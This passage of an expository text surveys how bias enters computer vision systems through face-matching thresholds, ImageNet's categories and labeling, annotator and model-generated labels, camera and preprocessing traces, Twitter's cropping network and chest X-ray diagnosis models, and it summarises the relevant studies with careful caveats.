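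This matters in police work, where a program compares one photograph with a whole database. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the face search used with the Police National Database, and its results became public in December 2025. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database still returned a candidate for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The figure for Black people combined very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). These rates apply to one program at one setting, and changing the setting could change them greatly.

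Comparing both kinds of error can help distinguish a badly placed threshold from a matcher that performs worse on one group. *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* tested ten networks trained on DiveFace, a collection with nearly equal numbers of women and men, in which about 40% of faces are white, 31% Asian and 29% Black. It used one threshold for everyone, chosen so that the two error rates were about equal overall. These are the results for the most accurate network.

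| Group | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Black | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| White | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Women | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Men | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Black people had fewer false matches but more false non-matches than the other two groups. This pattern would be expected if the shared threshold were slightly too strict for them, and lowering it a little would bring both rates closer to those of the other groups. Women had more errors of both kinds than men. Changing their threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the threshold alone can't explain that gap.

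All the gaps are under one percentage point, and this test did not show the large excess of false matches for Black people that NIST found. This is consistent with fairly balanced training data reducing gaps. But the two tests also used different photographs, and this one used a very loose threshold, at which about 3% of pairs showing different people were counted as matches. The study reports larger gaps at stricter thresholds. The same network's error rate rose from 3% to 19% on VGGFace2, another collection of faces, so balanced training data did not prevent a large increase in errors on photographs from an unfamiliar source.

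Make-up and facial hair may explain part of the remaining difference between the sexes, since women wear more make-up and men have more facial hair. Make-up was associated with more false matches and facial hair with fewer. But the study measured correlations, so it can't show whether make-up caused the false matches or was just more common among people the networks already mismatched for another reason.

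### Changing one thing at a time

One way to separate these causes is to vary only race or gender and keep everything else about the photographs the same. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan did this with artificial faces in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023). They started with 100 faces from an image generator and made six versions of each, one man and one woman for each apparent race (Black, East Asian and white). They then varied the pose, lighting, expression and age of every version in the same way. They combined the resulting 10,200 pictures into 48,000 pairs.

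Artificial faces have no true identity, so nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person. The researchers compared these judgements with the decisions of three publicly available face recognition networks. All three made the fewest errors on white faces. One did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed. When the lighting changed, results were fairly similar across groups, except that one network did worse on Black and East Asian women.

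Each group went through the same changes of pose and lighting, so differences in how the test photographs were taken are unlikely to explain the gaps. The gaps could still come from the networks' training collections having too few Black and East Asian faces, or worse photographs of them. The experiment didn't vary the training data, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The networks were also much better at telling two people apart when the two belonged to different groups. A test that pairs strangers at random will therefore contain many easy pairs, and its false match rate will understate the rate among people of the same race and gender.

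The image generator may have added its own bias. If it had learned from fewer Black faces, it might have drawn them with less variety, making different people look more alike. The human judges' answers didn't differ noticeably between groups, which is some evidence against this. But the judges may have come from a narrow range of places, and people tend to be better at recognising faces from their own group. The researchers also acknowledged that altering one trait of a face sometimes changed others by accident.

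## Who chooses the categories and who assigns the labels

A network can learn the wrong thing from distorted labels even if the image collection has the right mix of people and places. Labelling requires deciding which categories exist and which of them each image gets. Nobody can label a photograph "nurse" unless the collection has that category, and if it does, someone has to judge whether the woman in the picture is a nurse or just wearing white.

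### Categories taken from WordNet

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them from general to specific, with "coffee table" under "table". They set out to illustrate these nouns with photographs, although English has many nouns for things that a photograph can't show. The full collection has 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

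The problem is clearest in ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all of them. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories that were offensive, such as slurs, or that could cause offence when applied to a stranger, such as "orphan". These categories contained about 600,000 images, and the team announced plans to remove them. ImageNet's makers had already tried in 2009 to drop every word that WordNet marked as offensive, but missed many.

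Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 averaged 4 or more. Yang and colleagues advised against training on the other 1,081, which included "hobbyist" and "job candidate". The ratings were imperfect, since "daughter" scored 5.0 although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

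Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but the category still had pictures because search engines return the most distinctive images for a word. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional Bahamian costume, and the workers who check the images tend to accept them. A network may then learn the stereotype easily, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a category makes visual sense. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the people categories, it recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89% of the time, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts.

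Few systems learn ImageNet's categories for people, since its competition included only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. According to Smits and Wevers, the organisers picked the competition's 1,000 categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. The final list includes 24 breeds of terrier. Training on these categories therefore rewards a network for distinguishing breeds of terrier, but not for telling a nurse from a cashier.

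### Confirming a proposed label

ImageNet's labels came from search terms, which workers could only accept or reject for each picture. The makers searched the web for a category such as "whippet", showed workers a grid of the results with a definition, and asked them to click on every picture that contained a whippet and to ignore anything else in the picture. A picture entered the collection if enough workers clicked on it. The workers did not know what the other categories were.

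In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues studied the effects of this procedure on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They gathered about 14 possible labels for each picture by combining ImageNet's label with the predictions of ten networks. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers who judged the labels one at a time, as in the original procedure, accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. When workers saw the most likely labels together and had to pick one for each object, they chose far fewer labels. ImageNet's yes-or-no question had probably made its workers too willing to accept the label they were shown.

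More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was something other than the one ImageNet named. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may mostly show the wearer's military uniform. Networks' predictions still matched ImageNet's label for such pictures much more often than picking one of the objects at random would. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks exploit a pattern in the collection. Uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmets rarely appear in pictures labelled "military uniform", so a picture showing both probably came from a search for "pickelhaube".

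*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports similar behaviour, based on new labels for ImageNet's test pictures. Five workers considered up to eight possible labels for a picture at once and could accept several. Pictures of desktop computers usually also showed a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own categories. Choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label for these pictures about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time.

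A network could beat random choice just by naming the most prominent object. That strategy can't explain the results of Tsipras and colleagues for pictures whose label was not the main object, so networks seem to have learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns.

Recent networks had also overcome some of ImageNet's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues looked at pictures where a network disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two. Early networks were usually wrong in these cases, but recent ones were right more often than the original labels. The comparison may slightly favor the networks, because networks had proposed most of the candidate labels, and workers did not recheck pictures for which all the networks agreed with ImageNet.

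### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for labeling mistakes in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this method, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15% for a dataset of handwritten digits to about 10% for one of quick sketches.

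Later checks found many more errors in ImageNet than this method had. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) calculated error rates from two sets of new labels, the set by Beyer and colleagues and a newer one whose makers drew a box around every noticeable object.

| How people checked ImageNet's test labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Online workers checked only flagged pictures | 5.8% |
| Experts checked samples of flagged and unflagged pictures | Nearly 20% |
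| Workers accepted or rejected labels proposed by networks | 15.7% |
| Annotators boxed and named every noticeable object | 11.1% |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a wrong label. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study counted a label as an error if another label fitted the picture equally well. Without those cases, their figures imply an error rate of about 9%, close to the lowest of the later estimates.

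The number of labeling errors affects a network less than whether they follow a pattern. If workers label one plate in ten "bowl" at random, a network will still label a new plate correctly, because most similar pictures are labeled "plate". If they label every blue plate "bowl", the network will learn to do the same. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that most of the errors they found were systematic.

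They also reported that larger networks copied the errors more. They tested 34 networks on the mislabelled pictures that workers could correct. The network that best matched the original labels ranked 29th against the corrected labels, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. But the group included only pictures for which workers agreed with the guess of another network, ResNet-50. That favours ResNet-50, which rose to second, and probably ResNet-18, its smaller relative. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that size caused networks to copy the errors.

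Guo's results show that networks do not copy every labeling error. On 1,892 test pictures, all 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels disagreed with the given label. Of the pictures with a clear answer, 61% were labeled wrongly. These errors make up about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the test set.

### What people don't mention

When people describe a picture freely, they leave most of it out. They may call a yellow scooter yellow, but they rarely mention that a banana is yellow, because bananas usually are. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) studied this in captions and photo tags. They compared captions in the MS COCO dataset with its separate, more complete object labels, and found that people mentioned the kind of object they left out most often only about half the time it was present.

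A network trained directly on captions treats every unmentioned thing as absent, so it would learn that bananas are not yellow. Misra and colleagues instead split the prediction into two parts, whether something is in the picture and whether a person would mention it:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent).

Suppose a network assigns a 95% probability to a banana being yellow, but has learned that people mention the colour of a yellow banana only 5% of the time and never call other bananas yellow. It predicts a 4.75% chance that the caption includes "yellow". A caption without the word is consistent with that prediction, so training on it does little to lower the network's confidence about the colour.

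Misra and colleagues trained this network on captions alone and tested it on 73 kinds of object. Its mean average precision was 66.8, compared with 63.7 for an ordinary network trained on the same captions and 76.3 for one trained on the complete labels. The method closed about a quarter of the gap between those two networks. It also needed a starting assumption, because a caption that omits an object doesn't show whether the object was absent or just not worth mentioning. The researchers first assumed that people mention everything they see, and relaxed this later in training.

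### The same smile on men and women

Labels can also depend on who is in the picture. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) used a program to detect faces with both raised cheeks and raised corners of the mouth, the two muscle movements that together define a happy expression. The paper then compared how often the men and women with these expressions were labeled "happy".

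| Collection | Source | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

The differences were statistically significant in the three web collections but not in the two much smaller laboratory collections. In the web collections, annotators were also more likely to label men than women "angry" for the same facial movements. Chen and Joo think that experts vet laboratory pictures, while the people who label web pictures are not trained to set their stereotypes aside.

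Some of the gap could come from errors in the program. It was about equally accurate for men and women on 24,600 pictures that experts had coded, but if it wrongly reported smiles more often for men, more of the men counted as smiling in the table would not actually be smiling.

A network trained on ExpW learned the difference. Chen and Joo tested it on laboratory pictures in which the same share of men and women, 36.3%, were happy, and it labeled 39.2% of the women happy but only 33.4% of the men. They then changed some of the training labels so that men and women with the same muscle movements were equally likely to be labeled "happy". The gap shrank from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5, although they had also balanced the training pictures, which may have helped. In another experiment, they kept the original labels and trained the network to describe faces with the same muscle movements similarly,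 which reduced the average gap from 5.9 points to 0.6.

These corrections assume that muscle movements indicate the correct label, which makes sense for a smile but less so for subtler emotions. In *EmoNet-Face* (2025), pairs of people labelling emotions in artificial faces had an average agreement of only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes the low agreement mostly to ambiguous faces rather than careless labelling, which fits Crawford and Paglen's doubts about whether a photograph can show an emotion at all.

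*Refusal as Silence* (2024) cites a proposal to collect labels from people with varied backgrounds, because culture and training affect how they label gender and emotion. This could balance out opinions that differ between groups, but not a stereotype that most groups share.

### Galaxies too blurred to label

Some label errors come from the images rather than the labellers' opinions. In Galaxy Zoo 2, an online astronomy project, participants decided whether the galaxy in each picture was smooth or had features such as a disk. Blur can hide the disk and its spiral arms, so people often label a blurred disk galaxy "smooth", and experts make the same mistake.

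Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller (2023), in *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning*, trained a network on about 98,000 of these galaxies. They measured bias by how much the share of galaxies labeled as disks varied with image resolution among otherwise similar galaxies, with zero meaning no bias. The participants' labels scored 0.370 and the network's scored 0.378, so the network had learned the participants' bias almost exactly.

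The researchers then built a description of the mistake into training. They assumed that people never take a smooth galaxy for a disk, and that the chance of the opposite mistake is

P(labelled smooth if really a disk) = e^(−α²/(2θ²)),

where α is the galaxy's radius divided by the size of the blur. They estimated the constant θ at 11.25 by assuming that disks are equally common at every resolution. With that value, people would mislabel 67% of disk galaxies whose radius is 10 times the size of the blur, but only 3% of those whose radius is 30 times its size.

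Suppose the network gives a galaxy an 80% chance of having a disk. If α is 10, the chance that people would label it "smooth" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.67, or about 74%. A "smooth" label is then already likely under the network's prediction, so training on it barely changes the prediction. If α is 30, the chance is only 22%, so the same label shifts the prediction strongly towards "smooth".

This lowered the bias score to 0.287, about 22% below the score for the labels used to train the network. The score relies on much the same assumption as the correction, so pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope are better evidence. The researchers found sharp Hubble pictures of 11 galaxies that people had labelled "smooth" and the corrected network had classified as disks. Eight showed signs of spiral arms, and the other three were unclear.

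The improvement did not depend much on learned features. Medina-Rosales and colleagues applied a similar correction to a simple classifier that used three handcrafted measurements of each galaxy's shape and light. It scored 0.299, almost as good as the network. Both systems relied on a human assumption about how the labels went wrong.

Researchers can therefore sometimes model label bias and partly remove it, but only when they know its cause and can measure it in each picture. They can measure blur and, to some extent, muscle movements, but they have no such measure of whether someone looks like a hobbyist.

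### Labels written by other models

Models now produce many labels and captions, including the first labels for Open Images. For AffectNet, people labelled about 420,000 faces, and a network trained on those labels then labelled about 540,000 more. Among faces showing both facial movements associated with smiling, the gap between the shares of women and men labelled "happy" was 8.2 percentage points in the human labels and 2.7 in the network's. Among faces showing neither movement, the gap was 3.9 points in the human labels and 8.5 in the network's. Chen and Joo concluded that the network had inherited the bias, although people and the network labelled different faces, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable.

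Vision-language models have their own labelling biases. In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used four of these models to label pictures from standard collections. One used "bird" and "cat" too often, and another overused "horse". The models also rarely chose "none" when no label fitted. Given a picture of a porcupine and a list of labels that included "reel" and "radiator", one model chose "reel".

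The usefulness of the models' labels depended on the image collection. Pang and colleagues scored labels by how many of the objects in a picture they named, with a penalty for naming too many. On ImageNet, three of the four models scored between 0.79 and 0.86, while the original labels scored 0.57, partly because ImageNet gives only one label per picture. On CIFAR-10, whose small pictures usually show one object, the original labels scored 0.98 and the models scored between 0.65 and 0.82. These scores are rough because they come from 100 pictures per collection and the correct answers came largely from votes among the labelling methods.

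Models can sometimes correct human labels by using knowledge that the labellers lacked. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information using Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a system that works out a car's size by identifying its make and model. In one case, the laser scanner had captured only the rear half of a partly hidden car. The system recognised a second-generation Volvo XC90, which showed that the human label was 0.62 metres too short. Only a small number of the system's apparent errors turned out to be labelling mistakes like this one.

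Guo checked the labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fooled an earlier network. One person relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels and found about 10% of the originals wrong (uncertainty range 5% to 16%). Two vision-language models found only 4.0% wrong and missed most of the errors the person had caught.

*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined captions and other annotations that a model had rewritten. The model corrected some of the original errors but left others because the pictures were cropped or hard to read, and it added mistakes typical of such models. Its captions were also much more detailed than the single short sentence people often write, which may reduce reporting bias, though the researchers did not measure that.

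People can check the models' labels, but checking all of them would give up much of the saving. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask people to correct only the pictures where the models' labels conflict. This catches mistakes that one model makes and another doesn't. If all the models learned the same stereotype from the same web captions, their labels would agree and nobody would check them.

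## Cameras, file formats, cropping and resizing

A camera and several programs alter a photograph before anyone labels it. People chose their settings, usually to please a human viewer or save storage space, and seldom with a vision system in mind.

### From the sensor to the model

When someone photographs a dog with a phone, the phone sets the exposure, which determines how much light the sensor records. It then corrects the colours for the tint of the light, sharpens the edges and saves the picture as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards detail people are unlikely to miss. A common setting keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one colour value for each block of four, because human eyes are less sensitive to fine detail in colour.

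The vision system makes further changes. If the picture measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a typical program shrinks it to 299 by 224 and keeps the central square of 224 by 224, which cuts off a quarter of the scene. It then normalises each colour value:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation used for normalisation often come from ImageNet. For red, they are 0.485 and 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.714 becomes 1. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used ImageNet's values even for some networks that read chest X-rays. Normalisation does little harm by itself, since it only shifts and stretches the numbers, but compression and cropping permanently remove information.

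| Step | Typical default | What the default assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Medium average brightness | The subject is neither very dark nor very bright |
| Colour processing | Neutral colours and crisp edges | People will look at the picture |
| Compression | Less detail in colour than in brightness | The viewer has human eyes |
| Resizing | 224 by 224 pixels | Finer detail doesn't matter |
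| Cropping | Keep the centre | The subject is in the middle |
| Normalisation | ImageNet's mean and spread | New pictures resemble ImageNet's |

### Traces that encoders keep

Ramos and colleagues tested whether 47 encoders retain traces of this history. A good encoder might be expected to ignore most of it, since the JPEG setting, for example, doesn't change what a picture shows. The set included 24 image-text models, 11 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and 12 self-supervised networks. The team processed ordinary pictures in known ways, often too subtle for people to notice. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each encoder's output, keeping the encoder's weights fixed.

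Using some image-text models, the classifier identified the compression, sharpening and resizing settings of ImageNet pictures with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression, which had six settings, and 33% of the time for sharpening and resizing, which had three each. The method used to calculate new pixels during resizing was harder to identify. Self-supervised networks generally kept the least information about processing.

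Cameras also leave traces in photographs. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings. They covered the central 95% of each picture so that a classifier identifying the manufacturer could not rely on what the picture showed. Using only the remaining border, the classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every image-text model and more than 30% with some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

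These traces affect which pictures an encoder treats as similar. For one version of CLIP, 70.0% of the ten pictures most similar to a given photograph came from the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional). For five other encoders, the figure was between 53.1% and 59.0%. It would be about 50% if the two types were equally common and camera type had no effect. But this test used whole pictures, and people may photograph different things with phones, so subject matter probably explains some of the 70.0%.

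To rule that out, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one picture and had it search for the other picture of the same thing. Some encoders found it almost every time when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera. When the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the first picture, every encoder did worse, and image-text models generally got worse by the most. The success rate of one encoder that had almost always found the right picture fell below 85%.

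This is good evidence that the camera itself matters. It doesn't show which part of the camera is responsible, because the smartphones (2018 or later) and the other cameras (2014 or earlier) differed in their lenses, sensors and image-processing software.

### When processing matches the category

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces cause mistakes about what a picture shows. They classified each ImageNet test picture by a vote among the ten training pictures most similar to it according to the encoder, and varied how the processing of those pictures related to their categories.

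Suppose that sharing a category raises the similarity of two pictures by 0.10 and sharing a compression setting raises it by 0.04. The third column below gives the average advantage that pictures from the right category would have over the rest with these made-up numbers. The last column shows what happened in the experiment to the encoders most sensitive to processing.

| Arrangement | Which training pictures share the test picture's processing | Advantage in the example | Accuracy in the experiment |
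|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All | 0.10 | Baseline |
| Matched | Only the right category | 0.14 | Higher |
| Opposed | Only the wrong categories | 0.06 | Lower |
| Random | A random selection | 0.10 | Usually slightly lower |

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. The matched and opposed arrangements are deliberately extreme. To create them, Ramos and colleagues had to build a separate training set for each test picture. A milder version could easily occur in practice, for example if a shop's website compressed its product pictures heavily and a museum's did not.

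The traces did little damage in the random arrangement, which is closer to an ordinary mixed collection. An encoder can therefore keep a lot of information about file formats without making many more mistakes, as long as the formats are unrelated to the categories.

### A rule that removes the traces

Ramos and colleagues suspected that image-text models keep more traces because their makers use little augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images such as colour shifts and blur. Self-supervised networks usually train with these changes.

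To test this, the researchers trained an image-text model on about 15 million Flickr pictures, with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. They trained it both from scratch and from an existing model. In both cases, these changes made the processing much harder to identify and greatly reduced its effect on the model's answers. They also reduced traces of the camera, but less consistently.

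This experiment changed only the augmentation, so it is stronger evidence for the explanation than a comparison of finished models. But augmentation can't be the whole cause, because SigLIP, another image-text model, keeps relatively little information about compression even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

The result is evidence that removing human rules doesn't always remove bias. Engineers had decided that blur and exact colours shouldn't matter, and this rule made the model less dependent on how image files happened to be processed.

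### Faces recognised from a blank corner

Traces of how people took the pictures can also make a benchmark score misleading. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, trained convolutional networks on parts of pictures that did not show the subject. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes one experiment in which Dhar and Shamir cut a 20 by 20 pixel patch of background from the corner of each picture in the face dataset Yale Faces B. A network trained on these patches named the right person 87.8% of the time, although the patches contained no face or hair and looked blank. Guessing would be right 3.57% of the time, or once in 28.

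A network that scores 95% on the whole pictures therefore looks much less impressive. Comparing its score with guessing, as is usual, suggests that it has learned to recognise faces, but it could have reached most of that score from the corners. Neither the score nor the patch test shows whether it did, since a network trained on whole pictures might use the faces and ignore the background.

The problem is worst when all the pictures of one person or object come from a single session. Even slight differences in lighting or sensor noise between sessions can then identify the subject, and a network that uses them can score higher if the test set includes pictures from the same sessions. On patches from COIL-20, a collection of 20 objects photographed on a turntable, a network reached 27.8% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. On Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet with pictures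 from many sources, accuracy was about 17%, compared with 10% for guessing.

This weakness existed before deep learning became dominant. Erukude and colleagues report that in 2008 Shamir matched faces from background patches with accuracy far above chance.

For pictures with no blank background to test, Erukude and colleagues suggest a wavelet transform, which separates a picture's fine detail from its broad patterns. They expected accuracy to fall if a network relied on visible content, and to stay the same or rise if it relied on hidden traces. Accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette and rose from 70% to 80% on another Yale face collection.

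The method is less convincing than the blank patches. That Yale collection has 165 pictures, and the researchers tested on 15% of them, so a rise of ten points is only two or three pictures. The COIL-20 score stayed at 100%, which is weak evidence because it couldn't have risen.

### Twitter's automatic crop

Some preprocessing determines which people appear in a picture. Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically for its previews. It trained a network on records of where people had looked in pictures to predict the most eye-catching point of each photograph, then cropped the photograph around that point. In September 2020, users complained that the crop favoured people with lighter skin.

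In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested the company's cropping network on photographs of celebrities. They joined pictures of two people from different groups side by side and recorded which person the network chose. In 10,000 random pairings for each combination of groups, the network strongly favored women over men and, to a lesser degree, white people over Black people. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, it chose the woman 63.5% of the time.

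The network's racial preference depended on how the researchers presented the photographs. When it scored each photograph separately, it favoured Black men over white men instead of the reverse, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. It still favoured women over men. Yee and colleagues suggest that the network gave higher scores to high-contrast areas, and that lighter skin stood out more because most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds. When a Twitter user informally tested the network with white backgrounds, it favoured Black people. The researchers called their explanation speculative because they did not vary the background systematically.

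The cropping rule could also turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in which face was shown. If two faces scored 0.51 and 0.50, the program would crop around the first face every time. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores would have shown the second face almost half the time. Yee and colleagues call the effect of always taking the top score "argmax bias". It comes from one line of the cropping program, not from the features the network learned.

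Users had also complained that the program cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces. In samples of 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, Yee and colleagues found at most three crops per group that missed the head, usually because the network had picked out a number on a sports shirt or a badge. They still thought such a crop could demean a woman, because people who see the preview don't know why the program made it.

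Although no engineer seems to have written a preference for white people or women into Twitter's cropping program, people decided that every photograph has one best crop, that records of eye movements can identify it, and that software should choose it without asking the user. Those decisions would have remained even if the program had favored every group at equal rates, so Yee and colleagues recommended giving users more control. In May 2021, Twitter stopped using the network to crop any user's photographs.

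### X-ray views and missed diagnoses

In medicine, the way a technician takes an image can affect who receives treatment. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) found that networks more often classified ill patients as healthy if they were women, young, Black or Hispanic. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that networks could recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do.

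Gichoya and colleagues measured how well networks identified patients' race from X-rays using AUC, the chance that a network scores a random member of a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a random person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, while networks reading the X-rays of patients with similar body-mass indexes reached 0.92 to 0.99. Obvious differences in build therefore explain very little of the networks' performance.

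One possible clue is the direction of the X-ray beam. Technicians usually send it from back to front (a PA view), but often from front to back (an AP view) if the patient is very ill or can't stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* explains that AP views enlarge the outline of the heart and often have lower resolution. The mix of views also differed by race in the images counted in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), where AP views made up 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images.

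This difference is far too small to explain how well networks recognise race. Guessing whether a patient is White or Black from the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.54. But the difference could still contribute to missed diagnoses. Suppose a network misses 10% of ill patients in AP views and 30% in PA views, whatever their race, and that the shares above also hold for ill patients. It would then miss 16.2% of ill Black patients and 14.8% of ill White patients. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the network missed the same share of ill patients in both, would remove this gap.

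Lotter (2024) tried this remedy, which required knowing the view but not the patient's race. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, it reduced the difference in missed diagnoses between racial groups.

Later results suggest that the view isn't the whole explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models, each trained to detect one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia, from the output of one of nine encoders. They used X-rays from two American hospitals and looked at false alarms, where a model reports a finding that isn't there. At one hospital, the median gap between the racial groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, it was 6.

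When the researchers compared only X-rays with the same view from the same hospital, 102 of the 117 models still had a statistically significant racial gap in false alarms. None had a significant gap in how well it ranked patients with a finding above those without it (measured by AUC). The models therefore seemed to rank patients about equally well within each group but give some groups higher scores overall, the same threshold problem that can affect face matchers. However, the ranking test was not very sensitive and would typically have missed AUC gaps smaller than about 0.1 within a single view.

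The same pattern appeared with an untrained encoder, which had random weights. It had learned nothing about race or illness, so pretraining can't be the only source of the gap. The gap could come from the patients, the way technicians took the images, the diagnostic labels or the classifier trained on top.

Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that a group with more false alarms usually also has fewer missed cases, so a model may perform differently for that group rather than worse. The effect can still be serious when the model's task is to identify healthy patients, because a false alarm then means classifying an ill patient as healthy. When Glocker and colleagues set a shared threshold that produced this error for 20% of ill patients, the rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points higher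 in one collection and 5 points higher in another.

### Cropping to the lungs

If information about race is spread throughout an X-ray, removing everything but the lungs might help a network rely more on signs of illness. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to diagnose illness from X-rays prepared in four ways. They then froze each network and measured how well a classifier could identify race from the network's features. The table gives AUCs for images from a hospital not included in the training data.

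| Preparation | Recognising race | Diagnosing illness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resizing | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Black out everything outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Even out local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Cropping to a box made race slightly harder to recognise and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out the rest of the picture hid race better but made diagnosis noticeably worse. At the hospital whose images the networks had trained on, none of the methods much affected how well the networks recognised race.

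Sutariya and Petersen recommend the box, but there is only weak evidence that it makes diagnosis fairer. With it, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the new hospital and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 at the original one. Their networks were trained to diagnose illness rather than recognise race, which probably explains why their AUCs for race are so much lower than Gichoya and colleagues'.

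Studies of other preprocessing steps have found similar results. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation makes race harder to detect in medical images and improves fairness. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks recognising race from heart scans relied mostly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and flaws in the images. Cropping tightly around the heart made race harder to recognise. Because the crop removes both the patient's fat and the flaws introduced by scanning, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

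Race classifiers also seem to depend on local conditions. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on American chest X-rays recognised sex and age well in other countries, but their predictions of race differed substantially from national census figures. The classifiers may have partly learned how American hospitals take X-rays. The mismatch could also arise because hospital patients may not match the national population, and because American racial categories don't fit every country.

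### Accident or human bias

Most of the traces that Ramos and colleagues found are accidental. Whoever set a camera's JPEG quality did not choose it with dogs or any other category in mind, and the traces did little harm when the researchers assigned the processing at random. They become a bias when something links them to a category or a group of people. X-ray views are similar, although the link may not be pure chance. The view depends partly on how ill people are when they reach hospital, which can depend on their access to care.

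Some defaults contain human bias. Yee and colleagues recount how Kodak standardised film exposure using "Shirley cards", photographs of white women. Darker-skinned people came out underexposed. Unlike an arbitrary JPEG setting, this default would have disadvantaged them even if everyone had used the same camera and film, because the people who set it treated light skin as the standard.

Accidental differences between machines can also cause serious errors that aren't linked to any demographic group. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three breast cancer detection programs on images from GE and Philips machines. When the researchers set the threshold with GE images and applied it to Philips images, false alarms rose by 442%, 63% and 436%. When they did the reverse, the programs found 30%, 13% and 33% fewer cancers. The women screened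 at the different sites were similar, so this was not a demographic gap. It would become one if hospitals with GE machines mainly served one group of women and hospitals with Philips machines another.

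## Training on web images without human labels

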